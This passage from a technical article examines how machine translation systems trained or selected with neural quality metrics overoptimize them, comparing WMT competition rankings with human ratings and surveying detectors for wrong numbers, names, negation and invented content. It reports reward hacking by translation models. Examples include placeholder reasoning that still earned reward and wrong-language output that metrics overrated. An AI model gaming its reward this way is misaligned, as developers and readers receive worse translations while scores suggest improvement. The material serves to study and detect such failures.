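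$$\min_{r}\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{strong}}\left[r(x,y)\right].$$

If the system starts inventing content, those outputs become negative examples for training the next reward model. Each new reward model is also trained on some output from earlier rounds, so it doesn't lose the ability to detect old exploits.

GPT-4o's average rating of the subtitles on four criteria rose from 3.26 after the first training round to 3.68 after the second, then fell to 3.53 after the third. The CometKiwi score kept rising, from 65.2 to 66.3 to 66.5. Retraining the reward model delayed overoptimization but didn't prevent it. GPT-4o also wrote the strong translations, so its ratings aren't neutral, and part of the improvement may be imitation of its style.

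In experiments on news text, *RIVAL* also trained the reward model to predict a translation's BLEU score, which requires references only during the reward model's training. Without this second task, English–Chinese BLEU fell from 33.3 to 30.1 over the three rounds, while CometKiwi rose from 69.6 to 71.9. With it, BLEU rose from 34.8 to 39.4 and CometKiwi from 69.1 to 72.6.

### Is a fall in BLEU a change of style or a sign of damage?

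Feng and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared three rewards. They trained Qwen2.5 models on about 13,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs with BLEU, CometKiwi-23 or the sum of the two. These are the English–Chinese results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | BLEU | CometKiwi | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.1 | 63.4 | 69.8 |
| BLEU | 40.1 | 64.6 | 70.2 |
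| CometKiwi | 23.1 | 72.1 | 79.4 |
| BLEU and CometKiwi | 41.0 | 69.4 | 76.4 |

They conclude that the reward determines the style of translation. Training on BLEU produces literal translations, while training on CometKiwi produces freer ones that are faithful to the meaning. On this view, the system trained on CometKiwi conveys meaning best of the three, and its BLEU score fell by a quarter because it uses fewer of the reference's words.

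Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Translation with Thought*, interpret a similar result as reward hacking. When they trained only on COMET or CometKiwi, the reward stayed high while BLEU fell rapidly, which they attribute to vague paraphrases and words copied from the source. To fix this, they added BLEU to COMET, and both scores improved.

Both explanations are plausible. The 2021 MBR study showed that a fall in BLEU needn't mean worse quality. But English words left in a Chinese translation would also lower BLEU, and CometKiwi might not penalize them because it doesn't take the target language as an input. The rise in xCOMET doesn't show which explanation is right, since xCOMET also gave high scores to output in the wrong language. Counting the English words in the Chinese output would be an easy way to check for copying.

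Adding BLEU to the reward kept most of the gain in CometKiwi and even gave a slightly higher BLEU score than using BLEU alone. But BLEU requires references, so the developer loses the main benefit of a QE metric.

Feng and colleagues did see clear exploitation of another part of their reward, a point for writing out reasoning in a fixed format before the translation. LLaMA and Tower models often wrote placeholder text instead and still received the point. The reasoning contributed little, since a system trained to translate directly did about as well.

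Training on a neural metric can also go smoothly. *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings* (Ramos, Almeida et al., 2024) used xCOMET to mark the errors in each translation and gave every word its own reward, from 8 for a correct word to 1 for a critical error. The paper reports steady gains, even though rewarding every word could encourage padding. Two professional translators rated 200 English–German translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, word-level rewards raised the translators' average ratings from 64.5 to 66.9 and from 54.2 to 56.1, and a single xCOMET score per sentence did equally well. Conditions were favorable because the training texts had human translations and a system is unlikely to confuse English and German often.

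### Numbers, names and negation

None of these studies reports, among its main results, how often a system got numbers, names or negation wrong before and after training. The exploits they did document were easy to notice, because a reader can spot a Korean sentence or a list of whisky rules without comparing the translation with the source in detail. The central prediction one would draw from the tests with planted errors, that training on a QE metric makes wrong numbers, wrong names and lost negation more common, is therefore untested.

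There are only hints of what happens when a system is trained on reference-free metrics. In one example from *Mending the Holes*, the English source explains that a company began because its founder couldn't hear his doorbell from his garage workshop. The Chinese output omits the negated statement that he couldn't hear the bell and invents a claim that the company's main business was attracting customers with doorbells. MetricX scored this −3.70, a lighter penalty than it usually gives for one major error, but one example doesn't show how often this happens. The same study used name recognition only to clean its data, excluding some sentences made up mostly of names.

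Some checks of rewards before training have the same limitation. *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (2026) tested its reward, a mixture of CometKiwi and the sentence-similarity model LaBSE, on translations in 12 languages at six levels of quality, from a human translation to nonsense. The reward's correlation with these levels was always stronger than 0.81. A reward can pass such a test and still barely change when an otherwise excellent translation contains a wrong date.

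The closest thing to a direct test used a reference-based metric. *Incentivizing Parametric Knowledge via Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with COMET-22 as the reward and measured how well it translated culturally specific names. The system's xCOMET score rose from 74.5 to 78.3, but its accuracy on the names fell because COMET did not penalize fluent translations with the wrong name. When the reward instead checked whether the right name appeared, accuracy on names rose by 9 percentage points and xCOMET still rose by 1.25 points.

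## What translation competitions show about metric-optimized systems

WMT's main competition collects human ratings for dozens of translation systems at once. Some entrants tune their systems on neural metrics and others don't, so we can check whether metrics overrate the tuned ones. But entrants also differ in model size, data and prompting, so the comparison is much less controlled than the experiments above.

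### How the automatic ranking works

In 2025 the competition covered 60 systems, 36 from participating teams and 24 collected by the organizers. This was too many for human raters, so the organizers used an automatic ranking, AutoRank, to choose about 18 per language pair. They first took the eight highest-ranked "constrained" systems, which must be openly released and have at most 20 billion parameters, and then added the highest-ranked of the remaining systems.

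Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, describe how AutoRank combines five scores for most language pairs. Three come from trained metrics: MetricX-24 and xCOMET-XL, which use a reference, and CometKiwi-XL, which doesn't. The other two come from language models, GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A, prompted to rate each translation without a reference. If $x_s$ is the average score of system $s$ under one metric, the rescaled score is

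$$z_s=\frac{x_s-\text{median}}{\text{maximum}-\text{25th percentile}}.$$

The rescaling uses the 25th percentile instead of the minimum so that one terrible system can't compress the differences among the good ones. AutoRank averages the five rescaled scores and puts the result on a scale from 1 for the best of $N$ systems to $N$ for the worst. Gaps between AutoRank values therefore reflect differences in average score. For English–Czech, the top system got 1.0 and the runner-up 3.4.

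An entrant who uses one of these metrics to select translations or train a system directly improves its AutoRank, so the organizers warned of a bias towards systems that use MBR decoding or QE reranking. They averaged several kinds of metric to reduce this bias. But *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* points out that trained metrics often agree, and that some entrants had used GEMBA-ESA, the prompting method behind the two language-model scores, as a reward. The 2024 competition used an earlier version of AutoRank with fewer metrics.

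### Shy-hunyuan-MT

Shy-hunyuan-MT, a system with 7 billion parameters, ranked first by AutoRank in 15 of the 16 language pairs that humans evaluated. Its developers trained it with GRPO, using xCOMET-XXL and GEMBA as rewards. AutoRank used a smaller version of xCOMET-XXL, and it ran GEMBA on GPT-4.1 and Command A, while the developers ran GEMBA on DeepSeek V3.

Human raters ranked it lower. By average human score, it was the best machine system in only one of those 15 pairs, English–Korean. Its median rank was fourth, and its lowest ranks were seventh for English–Japanese and about twelfth for English–Egyptian Arabic. Counting statistical ties, it shared first place in two pairs, English–Korean and English–Italian.

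Shy-hunyuan-MT still did well for a small system. It won the constrained category in 10 language pairs, and in most pairs raters preferred it to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. AutoRank overstated Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead, but training on metrics evidently didn't ruin its translations. Without human ratings from before the GRPO training, we can't tell whether that training made them better or worse.

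### Other systems that used metrics

English–Japanese shows how varied the changes were. The table gives places among the 18 machine systems that humans evaluated.

| System | Reported use of metrics | Place by AutoRank | Place by human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | Reward in training | 1 | 7 |
| In2x | MBR decoding | 2 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None known | 3 | 1 |
| KIKIS | None | 6 | 13–14 |
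| Algharb | MBR decoding and QE | 7 | 2 |
| Mistral-Medium | None known | 10 | 3 |
| Claude 4 | None known | 12 | 8–10 |

At least nine of the 18 systems used MBR decoding, QE or a metric as a reward. Those nine fell about one place on average from the automatic to the human ranking, and the other nine rose by the same amount. This matches the organizers' warning, but the average shift is small compared with the differences between individual systems. In2x fell ten places, while Algharb, which used both MBR decoding and QE, rose five. Algharb also won English–Chinese outright after ranking fourth by AutoRank.

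Command A appeared twice, which allows a closer comparison. The organizers prompted the ordinary model with a generic instruction, and Cohere entered CommandA-WMT, a version with preference tuning, reasoning and MBR decoding. Lower AutoRanks and higher human scores are better.

| Language pair | AutoRank, Command A | AutoRank, CommandA-WMT | Human score, Command A | Human score, CommandA-WMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
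| Czech–Ukrainian | 4.6 | 1.3 | 86.4 | 88.7 |
| Czech–German | 4.8 | 2.1 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| English–Czech | 8.8 | 3.6 | 76.4 | 82.6 |
| English–Ukrainian | 7.4 | 3.9 | 84.0 | 86.3 |
| English–Italian | 8.4 | 2.6 | 73.2 | 75.5 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 | 4.1 | 74.0 | 34.6 |

AutoRank improved in all six language pairs. Human scores rose in four, fell slightly for Czech–German and collapsed for Egyptian Arabic. A developer who saw only AutoRank would have thought the Arabic version had improved about as much as the others.

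### Egyptian Arabic and the wrong variety of a language

Kocmi and colleagues report that systems asked to translate into Egyptian Arabic tended to produce Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. They expect QE metrics to fail to detect this, as many did in the earlier tests with related languages.

CommandA-WMT scored better than Command A on all three trained metrics, with CometKiwi rising from 0.533 to 0.621, but its human score was less than half of Command A's. CometKiwi ranked the 18 machine systems that humans evaluated in nearly the reverse of the human order, with a rank correlation of −0.82, calculated from the published averages. If the wrong variety explains most of the low human scores, as seems likely, the trained metrics rewarded this error rather than just missing it.

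The error can occur without optimization. AyaExpanse-8B, a general language model that the organizers simply prompted, got a human score of 2.0 against 77.0 for GPT-4.1, yet CometKiwi scored it higher, at 0.596 against 0.534. So Shy-hunyuan-MT's low human score of 3.2 doesn't show that GRPO caused it to use the wrong variety. But the comparison does show that CometKiwi would not have discouraged the error, and that a developer who selected or trained systems with this metric would have favored worse translations.

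### Did language-model judges reduce the bias?

The organizers added language-model judges partly to reduce the advantage of reranked systems, and they named the target language in the prompt so that the judges wouldn't give high scores to fluent output in the wrong language. The table compares the judges with the trained metrics on English–Czech. MetricX scores are negated, so higher is better in every column. The last row gives each score's rank correlation with the human scores of 19 machine systems, again calculated from the published averages.

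| System | CometKiwi-XL | xCOMET-XL | MetricX-24 | Command A as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.633 | 0.574 | −6.2 | 83.8 | 91.5 | 88.7 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 0.639 | −5.5 | 83.7 | 89.4 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.630 | 0.576 | −6.6 | 84.2 | 89.7 | 80.8 |
| Laniqo | 0.643 | 0.608 | −6.5 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 66.1 |
| *Correlation with humans* | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.95 | |

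Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on all three trained metrics but third with both judges, behind Gemini and GPT-4.1. The gap was much larger for Laniqo, which used MBR decoding and QE. It had the second-highest xCOMET score, but both judges ranked it last of the 19 systems and humans ranked it 17th. The judges were therefore far less susceptible to whatever had raised these systems' metric scores, even though Shy-hunyuan-MT had been trained on a judge of the same kind. Their scores were only two of the five used in the ranking, which was too few to correct it.

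The human scores for this pair come from a single annotator, so the exact correlations deserve some caution. The judges also had faults. GPT-4.1 ranked its own translations second, whereas the annotator ranked them sixth. Favouritism can't be the whole explanation, since another judge, Command A, ranked GPT-4.1's translations first.

For Egyptian Arabic, GPT-4.1's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the human scores, but its penalties were much too small. It gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0 and its own translations 84.1, while human raters gave them 3.2 and 77.0. Naming the target language in the prompt helped GPT-4.1 rank the systems, but not predict how heavily readers would penalize the wrong variety of Arabic.

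### The errors behind the rankings

For most language pairs, the human ratings don't include error categories, so we can't use them to check whether Shy-hunyuan-MT made more mistakes with numbers, names or negation than its rivals. More specific evidence comes from "test suites", which are extra texts that outside researchers use to probe particular weaknesses.

In a test suite covering 55 linguistic phenomena, English–Russian systems had high error rates for proper names, specialist terms and semantic roles (who did what to whom). Systems that used metrics did no worse as a group than those that didn't. Algharb and Wenyiil, which both used MBR decoding and QE, tied for first with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Shy-hunyuan-MT tied with GPT-4.1 and Claude 4. In another suite, systems translated first-person product reviews into Russian and Serbian, whose grammar can reveal the writer's gender. Most systems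 produced masculine forms more often than feminine ones, whether or not they had used metrics, and none produced feminine forms more often.

Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first for Icelandic, Russian and Serbian on a test suite of informal Reddit posts. But the suite used CometKiwi to score the translations, so its ranking partly repeats the bias of the automatic ranking. Some systems also scored higher by copying stretched words such as "mooooorreeee" instead of translating them.

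The most detailed analysis of the system's errors is for English–Serbian, where a translation researcher re-annotated 40 documents, marking both mistakes and unusually idiomatic passages.

| System | Words in errors | Words in idiomatic passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Human translation | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| GemTrans | 9.6% | 5.7% |

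Shy-hunyuan-MT's translations were more idiomatic than GPT-4.1's and had slightly fewer errors, so this sample doesn't suggest that it traded accuracy for fluency. GemTrans, which also used reinforcement learning, seems more likely to have done so. Its translations were the most idiomatic of the nine in the sample but had relatively many errors, often in grammatical agreement. The sample had only 40 documents and one annotator, so small differences are weak evidence.

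The Serbian results also show that a change in rank can be misleading. Among the machine systems, the translation system UvA-MT (not the metric of the same name) came fifth by AutoRank and twelfth by human score. It wrote almost everything in the Latin alphabet, although the task called for Cyrillic. Some raters therefore marked every word as an error, and scores for Latin-script segments ranged from 10 to 90. Someone who saw only the two rankings might have blamed reward exploitation for a drop that came at least partly from the choice of alphabet.

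Even the division between systems that used metrics and those that didn't is uncertain, partly because commercial developers rarely disclose their training methods. WMT26 also recommended the previous year's constrained systems as starting points, including the winning Hunyuan model. An entrant who builds on that model can inherit the effects of metric rewards without using a metric.

### The 2026 competition

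For 2026, the organizers planned to have humans evaluate every system except broken outliers, so that metrics would no longer determine which systems people saw. They also dropped the preliminary automatic ranking, which removed the yearly comparison between AutoRank and human scores. However, one 2026 entry came close to testing metric selection directly.

Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026, *In the Blind*) needed substitute references for language pairs without human translations. They generated candidates with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and used QE metrics to choose one per document. They then entered the chosen translations in the competition.

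Their first selector, which combined MetricX-24 and CometKiwi-XL, chose output in the wrong language for about 145 of 3,277 documents. It chose Russian for 51 of 198 English–Kazakh documents, and Ukrainian or Russian for 63 of 198 English–Belarusian ones. The version they submitted used MetricX with a penalty for the wrong language, which eliminated these cases. Without the penalty, it chose the wrong language for 162 documents, and the average MetricX score improved by only 0.05 on a 25-point scale. MetricX scored output in the right and wrong languages so similarly that the selector often chose the wrong one.

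Human raters then scored the submitted version. It matched the strongest systems where the selector had kept a translation from one of the two leading models, but elsewhere it scored up to 17 points lower on the 100-point ESA scale. The submitted version no longer had the language problem, so the remaining gap must have other causes. One is probably that metrics are poor at distinguishing between good translations. On the best-rated translations from 2025, MetricX had a correlation of 0.50 with human scores, compared with 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi.

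Language-model judges did better on a similar test. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) took eight translations of each source text from the 2025 competition and tried to pick the one that humans had rated highest. A random choice would succeed about 12.5% of the time. CometKiwi-22 succeeded 15.2% of the time for English–Chinese and 11.0% for English–Russian. GPT-5.4, which compared the translations in pairs, succeeded 19.7% and 36.0% of the time.

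*Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the official 2026 metric results for eight translation directions. At the system level, judges based on Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol had a soft pairwise accuracy of about 0.92, against 0.89 for chrF, 0.86 for COMET-22, 0.82 for xCOMET-XXL and 0.72 for CometKiwi-22. As in 2025, the trained metrics did worse than chrF, which simply measures character overlap. Entrants tuning their systems to these metrics may again be one reason. Another may be the references, which in WMT26 were machine translations that people had edited or software had selected.

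Entrants have already begun to optimize against the new judges. For their 2026 entry, Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each translate every text eight times, revising the previous attempt each time, then used Gemini 3.5 Flash to choose the best version. If a future competition used a similar judge for its automatic ranking, the ranking could favour such an entry, as AutoRank favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT.

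## How each kind of failure can be detected

In the competitions, human raters exposed problems only after developers had finished their systems. Developers can find many of the same problems earlier with detectors, programs that each look for one kind of error. Precision and recall measure how well a detector works. Precision is the share of flagged translations that are faulty, and recall is the share of faulty translations that the detector flags.

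### Numbers, units and names

The simplest check extracts every number from the source and looks for it in the translation. A naive version flags some correct translations, such as "15:00" for "3 pm". The script in the 2022 MBR study raised false alarms for about 3% of numbers.

*SALTED* (Raunak, Post and Menezes, 2022) reduces these false alarms by generating a list of acceptable forms for each number. For translation from English into German, the list includes other time and date formats, German separators ("10.000" for "10,000") and numbers in words ("zwölf" for "12"). The detector flags a translation if it contains none of the listed forms.

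One detection method flagged 67 of 250,000 translations by the system that won WMT's news task in 2021. Human checkers found a real error in 62 of them, a precision of 93%. The five false alarms involved fractions in unusual formats, such as "1.1/2 hours", which the system had correctly translated as "eineinhalb".

Raunak and colleagues didn't measure recall, but the check's design implies that it misses some errors. It only requires each source number to appear somewhere in the translation, so it passes a translation that swaps two numbers or adds an invented one. Running the check in reverse, from translation to source, would catch the invented number but not the swap. Each accepted form of a number also lets some errors through. If the detector accepts "14:00" for "2:00", it can't catch a translation that moves a 2 a.m. departure to the afternoon.

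To detect mistranslated units, Raunak and colleagues wrote a table of acceptable translations. The first version of the check had a precision of 72%, because it flagged loose expressions such as cameras watching "every inch" of a street. When they limited the check to units that follow a number, precision rose to 94%. Filling gaps in the table, such as "Morgen" for "acres", raised precision to 100% on a sample of 100 flagged translations. The rule counts "16 km" for "10 miles" as an error, on the grounds that translation systems can't be trusted with arithmetic. A developer whose readers expect metric units would need a different rule.

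Unit errors show why a general metric can't replace such checks. Raunak and colleagues took 100 confirmed unit errors from a million translations and ranked the whole million with COMET-QE, a QE version of COMET. The 100,000 lowest-scoring translations contained only three of the errors, whereas a random 100,000 would contain about ten. In one example, the source tells children to stay at least six feet apart. COMET-QE rewarded the error, giving 8.73 to a German translation with "sechs Meter" (six metres) and 6.00 to an otherwise identical translation with the correct "sechs Fuß".

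These errors are too rare to find with an ordinary test set. In January 2021, seven detectors flagged 318 of 100,000 translations by Google's system, 54 by Amazon's and 25 by Microsoft's. Because the detectors need no reference translation, a developer can run them on as much untranslated text as the budget allows. Choosing difficult inputs also helps; *As Easy as 1, 2, 3* (2021) used them to find number errors in commercial systems.

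Names are harder to check, and *SALTED* has no detector for them. When two languages share an alphabet, a program can check whether a name is spelled the same in the source and the translation, though place names often change ("München", "Munich"). When the scripts differ, it needs a list of accepted spellings. *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2022) gives the example of a system that translated the Chinese name of Elaine Chao, then US transportation secretary, as "Zhao Xiaolan". A detector that compares pronunciation would accept this, although few English readers would know who it was. A developer who has a reference translation can compare its names directly with those in the output, as the MBR study did.

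### Negation

A lost negation can be detected with an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates the probability that one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. An accurate translation and its reference should imply each other, and a lost "not" breaks the implication in both directions. Counting negative words doesn't work as well, because "unsafe" means the same as "not safe" but contains no separate negative word.

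Chen and Eger turned this into a metric by averaging the two entailment probabilities:

$$N=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[e(r\rightarrow h)+e(h\rightarrow r)\right],$$

where $h$ is the translation and $r$ the reference, or the source if there is no reference.

The test used pairs much like those in the hardest level of ACES. With the reference "Emerging economies will remain weak", for example, the metric had to score "Emerging markets will remain weak" higher than "Emerging economies won't remain weak". The table gives the share of correct choices for all errors of meaning, which include negation, numbers, names, additions and omissions.

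| Metric | With a reference | Without a reference |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 27% | – |
| BERTScore | 61% | – |
| COMET | 67% | 75% |
| BLEURT | 80% | – |
| Best entailment metric | 92% | 86% |

On negation alone, the entailment metrics were right more than 90% of the time when given a reference. The results may be slightly inflated, because Chen and Eger used the same data to help choose how to combine the probabilities.

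The entailment metrics did badly as general measures of quality. They performed near chance on word order, spelling and agreement errors. With a reference, their scores for individual segments correlated at about 0.45 with human ratings, compared with about 0.7 for COMET and BLEURT. Without a reference, the correlation was at most 0.22, compared with 0.62 for COMET. Some of the gap is probably because an acceptable free translation may not strictly imply the reference.

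An entailment model is therefore more useful for flagging possible errors than for replacing a metric. It can also be combined with an existing metric, as Chen and Eger did by giving the entailment model a weight of 20% and the metric 80%. With a reference, this improved the accuracy of COMET and BLEURT on planted errors by about 10–20%, while their agreement with human ratings hardly changed. Without a reference, accuracy improved by only 6–7%.

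### Invented and missing content

*HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for detectors of invented and missing content. It uses real errors, which professional translators marked in NLLB's output in 18 translation directions. This matters because detectors that do well on artificially induced hallucinations may not do well on natural ones.

The benchmark supports comparisons between several approaches:

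- *Log-probability* is the translation system's own confidence in its output. A low value is suspicious.
- *ALTI* traces how much the source contributed to each word of the translation. A reversed version measures how much the system used each source word, which should reveal omissions.
- *LaBSE* converts the source and the translation into one vector each and compares them.
- *BLASER 2.0-QE* is a QE metric that predicts how similar the two texts are in meaning.
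- *Word alignment*, as in the WALAR reward, looks for words in one text that have no partner in the other.

Ordinary alignment programs are poor at finding invented or omitted words because they are built on the assumption that nearly every word has a partner. If a system translates "cat" as "dog", they will usually pair the two. *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024) solves this by adding an empty word to the source sentence. It measures the distance between the vectors of every source word and every translated word, and normally places the empty word at the median distance from all of them. It then finds the pairing with the smallest total distance. A translated word that is far from every source word is paired with the empty word and counts as probably invented. To find omissions, the method adds the empty word to the translation instead.

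The table gives Huang and colleagues' results on the benchmark. Each figure is the percentage of pairs of translations with different severities that the detector ordered correctly, so chance is 50.

| Detector | Invented, high-resource | Invented, low-resource | Missing, high-resource | Missing, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 88 | 70 | 54 | 53 |
| ALTI | 78 | 71 | 46 | 49 |
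| Reversed ALTI | 59 | 57 | 78 | 73 |
| LaBSE | 89 | 66 | 76 | 67 |
| BLASER 2.0-QE | 89 | 79 | 80 | 67 |
| OTTAWA | 91 | 67 | 81 | 76 |

OTTAWA scored 91 on detecting invented content in high-resource languages, while a standard aligner with the same word vectors but without the empty word scored 81. OTTAWA also distinguishes invented content from omitted content, whereas a low LaBSE similarity could result from either.

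Log-probability detects invented content well but is almost useless for detecting omissions, because a system can assign high probability to a translation that stops too early. Most detectors get much worse in low-resource languages, which are also where optimization did the most damage, as previous sections showed. The entailment model that Dale and colleagues tested performed almost at chance in those languages.

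A score of 89 overstates how useful a detector is when errors are rare. Suppose a detector's scores are normally distributed with equal spread for good and faulty translations. To catch 90% of the faulty ones, it would also flag about a third of the good ones. If 10 of 1,000 translations contain invented content, it would catch nine of them and raise over 300 false alarms. That is too many for someone to read, though a steady rise in the number of flagged translations would still be informative.

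A correct translation can have a low log-probability because it contains a rare word, as happened when NLLB correctly copied the one-word sentence "Kemet." into Spanish. When the system turned a timestamp into a Spanish sentence about a social security bill, every detector that Dale and colleagues show for the example gave a suspicious score. Small additions are harder to detect. The translators marked "de Representantes" as invented in a translation of "Speaker of the House", but LaBSE gave the sentence a similarity of 0.96. This addition is harmless, but the benchmark grades severity by the number of words rather than their consequences, so it can't show whether detectors would catch a short addition that mattered.

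Log-probability has another weakness during training, because a system that learns to invent content also learns to assign it high probability. The hotel review that BLEURT rewarded would get a high log-probability and so appear very safe. A developer can avoid this problem by computing the probability with a frozen copy of the system from before training.

Language models can also act as detectors. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether open models could identify the faulty one of two translations when given the source sentence. Each of the four translation directions had 100 test items, mostly from ACES, with errors such as wrong numbers, names and dates, lost negation and additions. Averaged over different English prompts, Mixtral-8x7B had F1 scores between 0.79 and 0.82. A much smaller entailment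 model scored between 0.73 and 0.88 and did better than Mixtral in one direction, French–English.

The wording of the prompt sometimes made a large difference. For German–English, Llama-3-70B scored 0.20 when a German prompt asked which translation was a "hallucination" without defining the word, and 0.87 when the prompt defined it and told the model to act as an expert judge. Mixtral-8x22B did worse than a smaller model in the same family, partly because it often answered that both translations were faulty or that neither was. These models are several generations old, so newer ones are probably more reliable. But picking the hallucination from two translations is easier than monitoring, in which a detector sees one translation and has to decide whether anything is wrong with it.

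Since detectors have different weaknesses, combining them should help. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) does this for Sinhala–English with a weighted sum of a trained detector's score, the log-probability and the LaBSE similarity. Across eight systems, the correlation between the first two ranged from −0.10 to −0.44, so each contains much information that the other lacks.

*HalOmi* leaves out garbled and wrong-language text, so its results don't apply to these failures. The language identifiers and length limits that developers used as penalties in QE training can also flag them.

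### Universal translations

A universal translation is easy to notice once it becomes common, because the same output appears for many different sources. *SALTED* flags an output if at least five sources of different lengths produce it. This check found five sentence fragments that Microsoft's 2021 system had all translated as "== Weblinks ==== Einzelnachweise ==", German Wikipedia's headings for external links and references. The fragments included "Downtown L. A." and "The Cougars are supposed to play No."

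The same rule would have caught the hotel review, but its precision is uncertain. In the test that gave 93% for numbers, the hallucination detector flagged only one translation, so its perfect score means little. The rule may also flag correct translations, because a short reply such as "Thank you very much" can translate several sources. It misses outputs that vary slightly between sources. Ignoring case and punctuation helps, and counting repeated phrases instead of whole outputs would also catch a universal suffix attached to correct translations.

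A swapped-source test can reveal the problem more directly. It scores every translation twice with the metric used as the reward, once with its own source and once with the source of another sentence. If the metric uses a reference, the test swaps that as well. For $N$ translations, the average gap is

$$G=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[R(x_i,y_i)-R(x_{k(i)},y_i)\right],$$

where $k(i)$ is the index of a different sentence. A normal translation should lose most of its score when paired with the wrong source. COMET-22's average scores for real translations and unrelated sentences in English–German suggest a gap of about 0.46. A universal translation loses almost nothing, as the hotel review's high scores against unrelated references showed.

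The average gap can miss a partial collapse. If 36% of outputs are universal and the rest have a normal gap of 0.46, the average is still 0.29, so counting the translations with a gap near zero is better. The replacement source should come from another document, because neighbouring sentences may be similar enough to produce a small gap even when the translation is not universal. Short, generic sentences can also produce a small gap.

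This test needs no human ratings, and it works even if nobody has thought of the text that the metric overrates. But its false-alarm rate is unknown, and it can't detect errors that depend on the source. A translation with the wrong year, or one in the wrong language, still fits its own source much better than a random source. A correct translation with a universal suffix would also keep most of the gap between its score with its own source and its score with a random one.

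### Disagreement between metrics

All these detectors are designed for known kinds of failure. A more general sign of failure is disagreement between the metric used for optimization and other metrics. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* measured this disagreement for MBR decoding over 20 candidates from the translation model Tower-v2-7B. The table shows the English–Chinese results with COMET as the metric for choosing among candidates. Lower MetricX scores are better.

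| Metric | Greedy decoding | MBR with COMET |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 87.2 | 88.4 |
| CometKiwi | 81.2 | 82.0 |
| xCOMET | 87.3 | 88.0 |
| MetricX | 1.40 | 1.30 |
| BLEURT | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| chrF | 43.2 | 39.8 |

Without optimization, a COMET gain this large would mean that people preferred the higher-scoring system more than 90% of the time. But chrF fell by 3.5 points and BLEURT fell slightly. A developer who had checked only CometKiwi, xCOMET or MetricX would have seen an improvement, because neural metrics with similar training data and designs tend to share biases. Choosing translations with BLEURT instead also distorted COMET's scores for individual sentences, though less strongly.

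Sentence-level scores show where the disagreement between metrics comes from. When a larger version of Tower replaced the smaller one, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. With COMET-based MBR decoding, they agreed on about 63%, but COMET rose while chrF fell for roughly a third of sentences. A similar shift appeared between COMET and human ratings in WMT24 data. The sentences where the two metrics disagree are therefore the ones to read first. Some will be freer translations, as the earlier debate over falling BLEU scores showed, so disagreement alone doesn't establish that quality fell.

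The same problem occurs with prompted language models. For Chinese–English, choosing translations with the judge model Prometheus 2 raised its own average score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.6 to 80.8. Using a metric only to filter training data had a milder effect. Each metric favoured the system trained on data it had selected, but most metrics rated filtering above random selection.

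### Correcting an inflated score

*Adding Chocolate to Mint* also proposes a correction called MINTADJUST, which estimates the score a metric would have given a system that hadn't been optimized for it. To correct COMET scores, the method takes translations from a system that didn't use COMET and scores them with COMET and several other metrics. A random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, learns to predict the COMET score from the other scores. Its predictions for the optimized system then replace that system's actual COMET scores.

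Suppose translations with a certain combination of chrF, xCOMET and MetricX scores normally get about 0.84 from COMET. If an optimized translation has the same combination but gets 0.88, the method treats the extra 0.04 as inflation and uses 0.84.

The test compared Tower-v2, a WMT24 entrant that used COMET-based MBR decoding, with the other entrants in 11 language pairs. The figures are soft pairwise accuracies, so higher is better.

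| Score | All comparisons | Comparisons with the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| AutoRank | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Overall, the correction was no better than the inflated metric, and it was only slightly better against the strongest systems. A variant that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other entrants reached 0.866 overall. But this was the best of many variants tried on the same data, so the figure is probably too high.

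Optimizing COMET also inflates scores from the other metrics used to correct it. If they all miss a wrong name, the predicted score will miss it too. The test also covered only one optimized system, whose translations were still broadly similar to ordinary ones after MBR decoding. For the hotel review, a random forest would have to predict scores for combinations it had never seen.

### Adding a few human ratings

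Human ratings can correct a metric without relying on other metrics. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, adapted a statistical method called prediction-powered inference to comparisons between translation systems. People rate both systems' translations for a small random sample of sources, while the metric scores those and many more. The estimated difference in quality is

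$$\hat\delta=\lambda\,\overline{\Delta F}_{\text{unrated}}+\left(\overline{\Delta H}_{\text{rated}}-\lambda\,\overline{\Delta F}_{\text{rated}}\right),$$

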